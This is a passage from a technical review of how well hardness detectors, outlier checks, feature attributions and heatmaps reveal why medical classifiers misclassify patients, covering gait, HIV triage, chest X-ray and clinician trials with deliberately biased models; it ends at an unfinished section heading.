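These results show how well detectors separate hard cases from easy ones. They don't show that a detector can tell a mislabelled patient from an atypical one, since each detector produces a single score and any of the three causes can make it high. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that the methods cannot identify which type of hardness a dataset contains. The detectors also performed worst on plausible wrong labels and atypical cases, which matter most for a misclassified patient because doctors rarely choose a diagnosis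 at random. A magnified photograph is also only a rough substitute for a rare disease.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tries to separate mislabelled images from difficult but correctly labelled ones. It uses entropy, which is high when a model divides its probability evenly between classes. During training, entropy usually falls steadily for correctly labelled images and stays fairly high for mislabelled ones, but it can also stay high for difficult images with correct labels. The method therefore also tracks whether the model's prediction agrees with the label over time. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) instead averages several hardness scores, including a nearest-neighbour measure and Mahalanobis distance, into one number meant to cover mislabelled, ill-posed and atypical cases. This number is useful for deciding which cases to review first, but it gives even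 less indication of the cause.

### Outliers as a cause of model failure

Dindorf and colleagues suggested that their misclassified gait cycle might be an outlier, which sounds like an alternative to saying that the model failed. It is better to treat it as a possible cause of failure. Whether a case is an outlier depends on its measurements and the training data. Whether the model failed depends on its prediction and the patient's actual condition. Every combination is possible:

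| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ordinary case** | Most patients | A patient whose measurements are typical of healthy people |
| **Outlier** | A patient with an extreme limp | P4, with the reversed asymmetry |

Outliers can be very easy to classify. In the four-measurement gait example, suppose a patient's hip range is four standard deviations below the mean and the other three measurements are average. Almost no one else in the data moves like this, but the model correctly classifies the person as a patient, with log-odds of +6 (a probability of 99.8%). Severe disease often produces outliers of this kind.

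In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a network that classified 93.7% of their original photographs correctly. When they brightened the images in three steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Even at the brightest level, the network recognised a picture of a cat, which they count as an outlier classified correctly. They also use the brightened images to argue that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. At the first level, the network still classified four in five images correctly, and it is unclear whether those images should count as outliers.

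Models also commonly misclassify ordinary cases, such as the seven missed admissions among the 25 emergency patients with identical inputs. *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples* (2026) looked for outliers among the hard cases in a cholesterol dataset, including cases that the model had misclassified with high confidence. Using z-scores with limits of 3 and then 4, it found no statistical evidence that the hard cases were outliers. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because a z-score would also have missed the person with hip ranges of 2 and −2.

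Guérin and colleagues tested how many of a network's errors a perfect outlier detector, one that rejects every outlier and accepts everything else, would catch. They mixed ordinary test images with outliers in 54 combinations of data and network. Even when the outliers belonged to classes the network wasn't trained on, so that every prediction about them was wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most of the tests. It missed more when the outliers were altered versions of familiar images.

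In a clinic, outliers may account for only a small share of misclassified patients if outliers are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are outliers, and the model misclassifies half of them and 5% of the others. That makes 5 errors among outliers and about 50 among ordinary patients. A perfect outlier detector would catch only about one error in eleven, even though outliers are ten times as likely as other patients to be misclassified.

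Finding that a misclassified patient is an outlier doesn't show that the unusual measurements caused the error, since the model might have made the same error on an ordinary patient with the same condition. Unfamiliarity is a likely cause if the model makes more errors on cases that are equally far from the training data in a similar way. The evidence is stronger if adding such cases to the training data corrects the error. A lack of similar training cases competes with other explanations of model failure, such as a shortcut or a misplaced threshold, because each calls for a different repair.

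The distance used to judge whether a misclassified patient is an outlier should not come only from the classifier that made the error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports that every detector it tested on a set of small photographs was better at distinguishing outliers from correctly classified ordinary images than from misclassified ones. The detectors thus scored many misclassified images like outliers, although these images came from the same source as the rest. Similarly, Guérin and colleagues' network misclassified 127 of 50,000 training images, and in a two-dimensional plot of the network's features, many of the 127 lay well away from the compact clusters of their own classes. This almost follows from the method, because a network that mistakes a cat for a dog has usually placed it away from the other cats. Calling a misclassified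 patient an outlier on this basis therefore partly restates the error. Distances between the original measurements avoid this circularity, though they are less informative for images.

### Attributions where the model extrapolates

Attributions are least dependable for outliers, partly because the training data don't determine how the model should behave there. Suppose that in every training case the left hip range L equals the right hip range R. The following three models then give the same log-odds of "patient" for all of them:

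| Model | Log-odds for (2, 2) | Log-odds for (2, −2) | Contributions of left and right hip for (2, −2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2L | −4 | −4 | −4 and 0 |
| −2R | −4 | +4 | 0 and +4 |
| −L − R | −4 | 0 | −2 and +2 |

No accuracy test on similar data could distinguish these models, but for the patient at (2, −2), one predicts "healthy", one predicts "patient", and one is exactly at the threshold. Each attribution describes its own model correctly, but chance in training determined which model was chosen. For the ordinary person at (2, 2), the three models agree on the prediction but divide the credit differently between the hips. The training data can't show that a difference between the hips is a sign of disease, because nobody in them had one.

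The baseline can also fit an outlier poorly. If a model was trained on adults, a child's Shapley values mostly reflect the differences between children and adults. A healthy toddler may have a resting heart rate of 110 beats per minute, which would be high for an adult. If the model associates a fast heart rate with illness, it will get a large contribution towards "ill". The same value would contribute almost nothing against a background of healthy toddlers, but a hospital that never treated toddlers has no such background data.

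LIME has a related problem with its neighbourhood. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that its explanations are unstable for patients in regions with little data and for those near the decision boundary. One possible cause is the weighting formula. Suppose the software draws its altered copies from the range of the training data, and the width σ is 2. For an ordinary patient, a copy at distance 1 gets about twice the weight of a copy at distance 2. For an outlier whose nearest copies are at distances 6 and 7, the nearer one gets about 26 times the weight of the other. A handful of copies then determines the explanation, and another run with different copies can give a different one. A larger σ would make the explanation more stable, but it would then describe the model's behaviour among ordinary patients instead of near the outlier.

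*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) raises more general doubts. It calls an explanation informative only if it narrows the set of models that could have produced a given prediction to a simpler set. It proves that Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees in general, but informative if the trees are shallow. Explanations based on how steeply the score changes are uninformative for smooth functions in general, but informative if the function is known to change slowly and bend little. These results apply to ordinary cases as well as outliers, and they depend on a demanding definition, since an explanation can rule out some models and still fail it. One remedy the paper discusses, requiring the explanation to hold throughout a small region around the case, is practical for a single patient. If a slight change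 in the patient's measurements reverses the main contributions, we shouldn't draw conclusions from them.

### The Spanish HIV triage study

*Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez, 2026) compares the attributions of distant cases with those of ordinary ones. Its classifier reads a patient's hospital notes and predicts whether doctors suspected HIV. The data came from 13,642 patients at one hospital near Madrid. Patients were labelled "suspected" if a doctor had ordered an HIV test and they had a condition for which European guidance recommends one. Of the 2,072 suspected patients, 172 had HIV. The researchers removed direct mentions of HIV and testing from the notes, so the model had to rely on other signs.

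The system decides a case automatically only if the case passes two checks, and otherwise defers it to a doctor. The first check, for ambiguity, requires that exactly one of the two classes remain plausible at a chosen error rate. The second uses Mahalanobis distance in the network's features. Suspected patients differ greatly from one another, so the researchers gave each class several centres and measured the distance to the nearest centre of the predicted class. They set each class's limit at the 99th percentile of distances among correctly classified validation patients.

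On its own, the distance check deferred only 1.2% of the 1,373 test patients and barely improved the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to missed patients than to false alarms. The score was about 0.82 with no deferrals, 0.83 with the distance check, 0.90 with the ambiguity check and 0.91 with both. Most of the errors the system avoided were therefore on ambiguous patients, not distant ones. A stricter distance limit would have deferred more patients, but the result fits the other evidence that many errors occur on ordinary cases.

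Morales-Sánchez and colleagues then calculated how much each word contributed to the score. They combined two sets of attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network drew on each word and each passage. They then masked each word throughout the record to see whether the score rose or fell. Finally, they averaged the results for each group of patients and compared them with the average for the validation patients.

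| Group | Words with high importance | Importance in validation patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 predictions of "suspected" deferred because of distance | schizoaffective, psychotic, vulvovaginitis | Near zero |
| Predictions of "not suspected" deferred because of distance | Essure (a gynaecological implant) | Treated by the researchers as an irrelevant artefact |
| 62 false positives decided automatically | hepatitis C, tuberculosis | Established reasons for an HIV test |

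The model based its false positives on familiar signs. Some of those patients arguably should have been tested for HIV, since hepatitis C and tuberculosis are reasons to test. These cases look typical, and the predictions are errors against a label that records only what doctors did. For the distant cases, by contrast, the model relied on words that had hardly mattered before. Morales-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the distance check identified predictions based on irrelevant details.

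That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The limit was the 99th percentile, so about 1% of ordinary patients would exceed it, and it flagged 1.2%. Many of the deferred patients may therefore have been the most unusual members of the same population, whom Seedat and colleagues would call atypical. With only 17 patients, one or two long psychiatric records could also affect the average, although the researchers reduced the weight of extreme values. Any small group of patients will have some words in common that are rare elsewhere, so a comparison with random groups of 17 ordinary patients would have made the result more convincing.

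The words may have been relevant. Some vaginal infections are more common in people with weakened immune systems, and a word can matter a great deal for patients with a rare condition but have near-zero importance on average. The comparison can't show whether the 17 predictions were wrong, but it does show that a distant patient's attribution can contain unfamiliar reasons, which a doctor could notice and check.

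The method can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Morales-Sánchez and colleagues left the ambiguous patients out of the comparison because conflicts between typical features made them hard to classify, and averages over single words can't capture those conflicts. An outlier like the person with hip ranges of 2 and −2 would present the same difficulty, since neither value would stand out in a list of contributions.

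## Whether an attribution can tell the three causes apart

Developers of medical classifiers often display a heatmap or a list of contributions beside each prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, describe the assumption behind this practice, which is that readers will notice when a model relies on the wrong part of an image. Anyone who wants to diagnose the cause of an error from its attribution has to assume more than that:

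1. The attribution describes the model's behaviour faithfully.
2. Wrong predictions have recognisably different attributions from right ones.
3. A reader who knows the disease can recognise the difference.
4. Model failure, patient status and outliers each produce a pattern of their own.

If only the last assumption failed, a reader could still notice that a prediction was wrong, but not why.

### Three patients with one attribution

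The four-measurement gait model gives log-odds of −1.3 to anyone with a hip range of 0.8, a knee range of 0.5 and an ankle rotation of 0.5, so it predicts "healthy". Suppose three hip patients all have these values.

| Patient's walk | Step width | Cause of the disagreement | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal again | 0 | Patient status | A physiotherapist's examination |
| A limp that shows only in the trunk, where there is no sensor | 0 | Model failure (missing input) | The same examination, or a trunk sensor |
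| Extremely wide steps, or a faulty recording of them | +6 | Outlier | A z-score for step width |

All three patients get the attribution from the worked gait example, with zero for step width, and have identical margins and counterfactuals. A method that accounts for correlations could give the patient with the wide steps a different attribution, but it could not separate the other two, because their measurements are the same.

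The example illustrates a general limit. Once the model and the baseline are fixed, an attribution φ(x) is a calculation on the patient's measurements x. The patient's actual condition s does not enter into it. In information theory, this gives

I(φ(x); s) ≤ I(x; s)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. An attribution can reveal at most as much about the patient's condition as the measurements do, and it may reveal less, as with the step width.

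An attribution can still be useful even though this argument rules out certainty. The argument applies equally to the margin, which is also calculated from the measurements, and measures of confidence do help to find errors. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, ran brain-scan classifiers 20 times per image with random parts of the network switched off, and measured the uncertainty of the average prediction. Setting aside the most uncertain 5% of 1,112 test images raised accuracy on the rest from about 96% to 98%, so the images set aside contained about half of all the errors.

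Every prediction already comes with a confidence score, so an attribution has to add something to it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) studies a different error check, whether a prediction stays the same under small changes to the input, but its reasoning applies to attributions too. An extra signal helps only if, among predictions with the same model output, it differs between the right and wrong ones. On clean data the check was redundant, and the paper recommends it only where something is known to have corrupted the confidence score.

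### Tests of faithfulness

An attribution that describes a model should change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and comparing the heatmaps before and after. The test can replace all the weights at once, work through the layers cumulatively, or replace one layer at a time while the others keep their trained weights. If a random weight of +0.2 replaced the hip's −1.5 in the gait model, the hip's contribution should change from −1.2 to +0.16. A method that still returned −1.2 would be describing the patient's hip rather than the model.

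*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes a companion test that shuffles the labels instead of changing the weights. The researcher trains a second network on the shuffled labels, and its heatmaps should differ clearly from those of the original network.

Several popular attribution methods fail tests that randomise a model's weights. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight methods on two sets of medical images, and five failed weight randomisation on one set and two failed on the other. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), Grad-CAM's maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights or labels of a pneumonia classifier, while three other methods' maps changed little. In *Debugging Tests for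 Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) found that a family of methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly responds to the weights in the layers nearest the output.

According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the test's result depends on the images and the task. The paper found that guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A map of random noise computed from the weights would change completely with new weights, so it would pass without showing which regions mattered.

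*Feature salience* (2026) argues that attributions follow how prominent a feature is in the input rather than how informative it is for the task. Its main example is a well-known study in which heatmaps from a classifier of cars and horses highlighted a photographer's watermark that was linked to one class. Many people concluded from the study that heatmaps reveal shortcuts. If prominent marks attract high attributions anyway, the heatmap alone could not have shown that the classifier used the watermark as a shortcut. The same caution applies to a heatmap that highlights a chest drain.

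Grad-CAM does fairly well on these tests, and Shapley values are exact for a small linear model. Attributions still can't distinguish the three gait patients, so even a perfectly faithful attribution would not be enough to tell the three causes apart.

### Attributions of misclassified patients

Massafra, Fanizzi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing breast cancer invasive disease event classification through explainable artificial intelligence*, compared the Shapley values of correctly and wrongly classified patients. They used the records of 486 women in Bari, Italy, to predict whether breast cancer would return, or a new cancer appear, within five or ten years. They trained four kinds of classifier in 20 rounds and identified the patients that all four misclassified in at least 15 rounds. After repeating this once, they had 59 such patients for the five-year prediction and 64 for the ten-year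 one. Most had a new cancer event that the models missed.

On average, the Shapley values of these patients had the same signs and similar sizes as those of correctly classified patients from the opposite class. Massafra and colleagues show one pair from the ten-year model, which predicts an event when the score is above 0.49. Both women scored 0.01. They had the same type of surgery, no hormone therapy, and similar values for most tumour markers, and most of the values they shared pushed the prediction in the same direction. Only one of them remained free of cancer. A score of 0.01 is about as far below the threshold as possible, so the margin does not reveal the error either.

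Part of this result follows from the method. A woman whom four different models keep misclassifying presumably resembles patients in the other class, so her attribution should resemble theirs. The Shapley values of two patients with the same score must also have the same total, whether or not the model is right. The individual contributions could still have differed, but they mostly did not. Massafra and colleagues suggest that such patients respond differently to treatment because of factors outside the data, which would mean that these errors come from missing inputs.

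Ucuzal and Kıvrak (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Ovarian Cancer*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their classifier uses routine blood tests to separate malignant from benign ovarian masses in 309 women. They examined 27 missed cancers (their table of results implies 25) and found two patterns:

- In about 70% of cases, the tumour markers HE4 and CA125 were raised, but not by enough to outweigh features such as a young age that pushed towards "benign".
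- In about 30%, both markers were unexpectedly low and nothing else stood out.

They conclude that the errors are not random and affect women whose tumours are early or of a type that produces little of either marker. This is medically reasonable, but the data contain no cancer stages to test it against.

A bigger problem is that the missed cancers were compared with detected cancers. HE4 and CA125 contributed about 40% less in the missed ones, but weaker contributions towards "malignant" are almost inevitable in a missed cancer, because otherwise the model would have detected it. A doctor who sees the prediction "benign" needs to know how a missed cancer differs from a mass that really is benign, and for the women with low markers and nothing else remarkable, there may be no difference to see.

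The conflicting contributions in the larger group are more promising, because the margin does not show them. In the gait model, contributions of −1.2, −0.5 and +0.4 add up to −1.3, and so do −5.2, −0.5 and +4.4. The second patient has strong evidence on both sides and might be worth re-examining. One would have to check whether such conflict is more common in wrong predictions than in right ones with the same margin.

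Other medical studies offer weaker evidence. In *An Optimized and Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Prediction*, the people whom the model misclassified, whether as healthy or as diabetic, had blood values close to the diagnostic threshold. The margin already measures closeness to a threshold. *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, on a treatment for kidney failure, reports that the ten most important features were largely the same for true and false positives and negatives. This doesn't settle whether attributions can distinguish these groups, because groups with the same important features can still differ in how much each feature contributes.

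The clearest result in favour of attributions comes from outside medicine. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) uses explanations related to abductive explanations, which list enough of the input to guarantee the prediction. For handwritten digits and for traffic signs, it compared 500 correct with 500 incorrect predictions. Explanation size detected errors about as well as the model's confidence. An explanation can therefore help indicate whether a prediction is correct, at least for simple images from the same source as the training data.

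### The chest X-ray study

Chapagai and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale and included hospitals whose X-rays were not used in training. They trained two networks on the CXR14 collection of chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. One was a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and the other was a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from the NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, the models decided whether each of up to twelve findings, such as an enlarged heart, was present, which made 303,768 decisions per model.

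A flag here means a model's decision that a finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of flags were false positives, depending on the model and hospital, so there were many errors to detect.

They condensed each explanation into one number, anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, E is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame X-rays differently. Enrichment is a crude, automatic version of the comparison with clinical knowledge, since evidence for a lung disease should come from the chest.

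The researchers then measured how well enrichment and the margin separated correct from wrong flags. The figures below are AUROCs for Grad-CAM, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Hospital | DenseNet: enrichment | DenseNet: margin | ViT: enrichment | ViT: margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

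The margin was a modest guide everywhere. Enrichment was close to useless except for DenseNet in Hanoi, and even there the margin did better. Enrichment looked even worse for individual findings. It beat chance in 3 of 20 combinations of finding and hospital for DenseNet and in none of 23 for ViT, while the margin beat chance in 14 and 18, respectively. LIME and SHAP, tested on up to 500 X-rays per hospital, gave similar results.

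#### Adding enrichment to confidence

The main test was whether enrichment improves an error detector that already uses confidence. The basic detector combined the margin with the agreement between the model's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues fitted the detector with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then applied both versions to the other half and to the other hospitals. For flags, adding enrichment changed the AUROC by between −0.023 and +0.005. The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any hospital.

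The largest loss was for DenseNet in Hanoi, because flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right there, whereas at the NIH they were slightly more likely to be wrong than others with similar confidence. The detector had therefore learned from the NIH data to treat enrichment as a sign of error. Refitting it with labels from Hanoi reversed the weight on enrichment but still brought no clear improvement.

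Chapagai and colleagues say the mix of findings explains much of the reversal. In Hanoi, DenseNet flagged infiltration (a hazy shadow in the lung) on 195 X-rays, with a median enrichment of 1.33. Only 58 X-rays showed infiltration, so at least 137 of these flags were wrong. Flags for an enlarged heart had a median enrichment of 1.94, and 309 X-rays showed one. If most of the heart flags were correct, correct flags would tend to have higher enrichment overall, even if enrichment did not differ between correct and wrong flags for either finding.

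The difference in labels may also have contributed. A program extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while panels of radiologists labelled the X-rays from the other hospitals. Some of the "false positives" at the NIH were probably real findings that the labels had missed, so their maps would look like those of correct flags.

#### Why a faithful map adds so little

Both networks passed the weight-randomisation test, so their maps did depend on what they had learned. For DenseNet, there is even an exact link between map and score. Its last step averages each feature map Aₖ over H × W positions, multiplies the average by a weight wₖ and adds a constant b. The score for a finding is

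z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ Aₖ(u, v)

The class activation map, M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v), uses the same weights and feature maps. Summing it over the image gives

Σᵤᵥ M(u, v) = HW × (z − b)

so the average value of the map equals the score minus a constant. For a network of this kind, Grad-CAM is this map with the negative values set to zero, apart from a constant factor. The heatmap therefore takes the evidence that produced the score and lays it out over the image. A confident false positive has a strong map for the same reason that a confident true positive does.

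The identity fixes only the total, so the location of the evidence could still have been informative. For flags, enrichment and the margin were almost uncorrelated, so enrichment wasn't redundant with the margin. But the evidence for a false positive usually lay in the chest, as did the evidence for a real finding.

#### Thresholds and missed findings

The NIH thresholds transferred badly. DenseNet detected 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only one of 121 (under 1%) at Stanford. It still generally scored patients with oedema higher than those without it, with an AUROC above 0.82. A misplaced threshold caused this large-scale model failure, and no attribution could have shown that the threshold was at fault, as was also true for the gait patient.

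Missed findings correspond to the patient classified as healthy. For these, the researchers examined the map for the finding that the model had classified as absent. For DenseNet, the maps of missed findings were more concentrated in the chest than those of correct negatives. High enrichment, used as a sign of error, has an AUROC of 0.65 at the NIH, 0.70 at Stanford and 0.78 in Hanoi, compared with 0.83, 0.70 and 0.84 for the margin. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which clear evidence for the disease fell just short of the threshold.

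A detector fitted at the NIH gained at most 0.008 in AUROC from enrichment. When the detector was refitted with local labels, however, enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings at Stanford by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for ViT, and in Hanoi by 0.024 for DenseNet. These are the study's best results for attributions, and they concern the error that matters most here. But they come from an exploratory analysis and require labelled cases from the new hospital, which Chapagai and colleagues think are better used to set new thresholds. Enrichment may also have been compensating for the bad thresholds at Stanford, in which case new thresholds would remove much of the benefit.

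#### Limits of the study

The study tested only one summary of each explanation, and that summary was lenient. A map for a collapsed lung gets full credit even if it centres on the heart, because the heart is in the chest. A radiologist would apply a stricter standard, but the researchers did not test how radiologists use the maps.

A stricter standard would reject many correct flags, though. When DenseNet correctly flagged a finding at Stanford, the peak of its Grad-CAM map lay inside the area that radiologists had outlined only 69% of the time, so a reader who rejected every flag with a misplaced peak would reject nearly a third of the correct ones.

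### Whether each cause has its own pattern

Chapagai and colleagues tested only whether a decision was wrong. Adebayo and colleagues came closer to testing the cause, because they deliberately created faults and compared the attributions. They tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on photographs of birds and dogs and on small pictures of clothes.

In one experiment, every bird was placed in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest to create a shortcut. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal usually shown in front of them. The attributions showed this shortcut, closely resembling a map of the background with a similarity of 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical.

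Wrong training labels had little effect on the attributions. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the attribution for a mislabelled picture with the attribution from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. A test patient's label has no effect on the attribution, because neither the model nor the attribution method uses it. Changing that label from "patient" to "healthy" turns an error into a correct prediction without changing the attribution.

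For outliers, the answer depended on how the researchers compared the maps. They gave pictures of clothes to a network trained only on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score, looked fairly similar to those of a network trained on clothes, with a similarity of 0.70. But the two networks' rankings of the pixels were unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.001. A calculation could detect this difference even if a person looking at the maps might miss it. However, the calculation needs a second network trained on similar cases, which may not exist for a patient with a rare condition.

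Of these faults, only the shortcut left a visible pattern, which was easy to see because it filled the background and the researchers knew where to look. A shortcut based on a missing chest drain would be far harder to spot. When Adebayo and colleagues showed attributions to 54 people, most judged the networks by their predictions rather than the attributions, but the task was recognising dog breeds, so this result may not apply to clinical work.

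### Implausible reasons and further checks

Attributions are more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. Suppose 10% of a model's predictions are wrong, and a doctor finds the attribution implausible for 20% of the wrong predictions and 5% of the right ones. An implausible attribution then raises the probability of an error from 10% to 31%, while a plausible one lowers it only to 9%.

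In one of Ucuzal and Kıvrak's cases, for example, a 66-year-old woman's HE4 and CA125 were each more than seven times the level at which the model's risk estimate rises sharply. The model still leaned clearly towards "benign", mainly because of a low value for AFP, another tumour marker. A low AFP is normal in healthy adults and also common in women with ovarian cancer, so a doctor would be unlikely to let it outweigh two strongly raised markers. Ucuzal and Kıvrak describe the case as classified malignant in one passage and benign in another, so it's unclear whether the prediction was wrong. But the attribution gives doctors good reason not to rely on the prediction, and developers reason to examine how the model uses AFP.

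The next step is usually to look at other cases. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes a network that mistook a jay for a little blue heron, with "wetland habitat" among the reasons. That reason became informative when the researchers looked at the training pictures, where most of the herons were in wetlands. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) searches the training data directly for the images that contributed most to an error. When a network classified a sheep as a dog, the search found a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep and a picture containing both a dog and a sheep. A hospital could use the same approach to find mislabelled or misleading training patients.

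Different attributions call for different checks:

| Attribution of the missed patient | What to check next |
| --- | --- |
| A normal or irrelevant value outweighs clear warning signs | How often the model is wrong about other patients with that value |
| A trace of treatment, such as a drain, contributes strongly | Error rates with and without it, among patients who are equally ill |
| One unreliable measurement decides the prediction | A repeat of that measurement |
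| Every contribution makes clinical sense | The patient, examined by someone who doesn't know the prediction |

For the misclassified cycle in the 2020 hip study, a sensible first check would be to retrain the classifier without ankle rotation, the less reliable of the two movements LIME identified, and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the sensor or the footwear becomes the main suspected cause. If the classifier still labels the cycle healthy, the next check would be the knee movement in the patient's other nineteen cycles.

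## Whether explanations help clinicians notice wrong predictions

The chest X-ray study scored its heatmaps with a formula, without having clinicians look at them. Clinicians know a patient's symptoms and history as well as the image, so an explanation might help them notice errors that a formula would not detect. Several research groups have tested this by showing clinicians right and wrong predictions, with and without explanations.

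The main worry in these experiments is automation bias, or undue deference to automated advice. Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and disregard good advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

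A useful explanation should make clinicians follow wrong predictions less often without making them reject more of the correct ones. Trust is a poor measure of this. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but more trust is harmful if clinicians extend it equally to wrong predictions.

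### Deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

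Each participant assessed two cases without help, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap with each prediction. Without help, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points.

| | Standard model | Biased model |
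| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard ones helped it. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Because the interval includes both a slight worsening and a recovery of more than half the loss, the trial doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless, but it does make it unlikely that they solve the problem.

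The result is more discouraging because these heatmaps should have made the model's fault easy to notice. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. In the published example, the patient has no pneumonia and the heatmap highlights bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of old age. The model relied on a shortcut, the kind of fault that attributions revealed most clearly in the experiments with birds and dogs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

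Accuracy alone doesn't show why they did so. Some may have ignored the heatmap, some may have seen the highlighted bones without realising that this was a reason to doubt the prediction, and some may have doubted the prediction but still let it influence them. Jabbour favours a version of the second possibility, saying that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. If she is right, training might help, but a clinician who never looks at the heatmap needs a different remedy.

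### Heatmaps for specialists

Specialists might make better use of heatmaps than hospital clinicians, who are not radiologists. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 medical geneticists, most with more than ten years of experience. They classified each of 18 photographs of children's faces as showing one of five genetic syndromes or an unaffected child, saw the model's prediction, and classified the photograph again. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw a heatmap and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model misclassified about one in three.

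| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in accuracy, model right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Change in accuracy, model wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Change in confidence, model right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Change in confidence, model wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Wrong predictions therefore harmed the geneticists' performance about as much with heatmaps as without them. The geneticists also rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and it fell somewhat more among those who saw a heatmap with a wrong prediction. They may have sensed an error without being able to correct it. The groups had only 13 and 18 people, so this evidence is weak, but lower confidence would be useful in a clinic if it led a doctor to order another test.

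The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and practice may explain part of it because the heatmaps always came last.

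Overall accuracy can also hide opposite effects of explanations on how clinicians judge right and wrong predictions. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) looked at wrong predictions separately. They surveyed 33 physicians and medical students (15% were students) about chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation or none. For each kind, participants saw one correct and one incorrect diagnosis. Across all kinds, about half of the participants trusted the incorrect diagnoses.

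Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses in this study. Participants also found them harder to understand than no explanation, with average ratings of 2.73 and 3.24 out of 5. They preferred a box drawn around the abnormality with a written report, but even with this combination, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. The comparison between explanations is weak because each kind had only one wrong diagnosis, so one difficult X-ray could have produced the difference. The finding that about half of the participants trusted false diagnoses is more reliable because it comes from all the kinds together.

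### Written explanations of skin images

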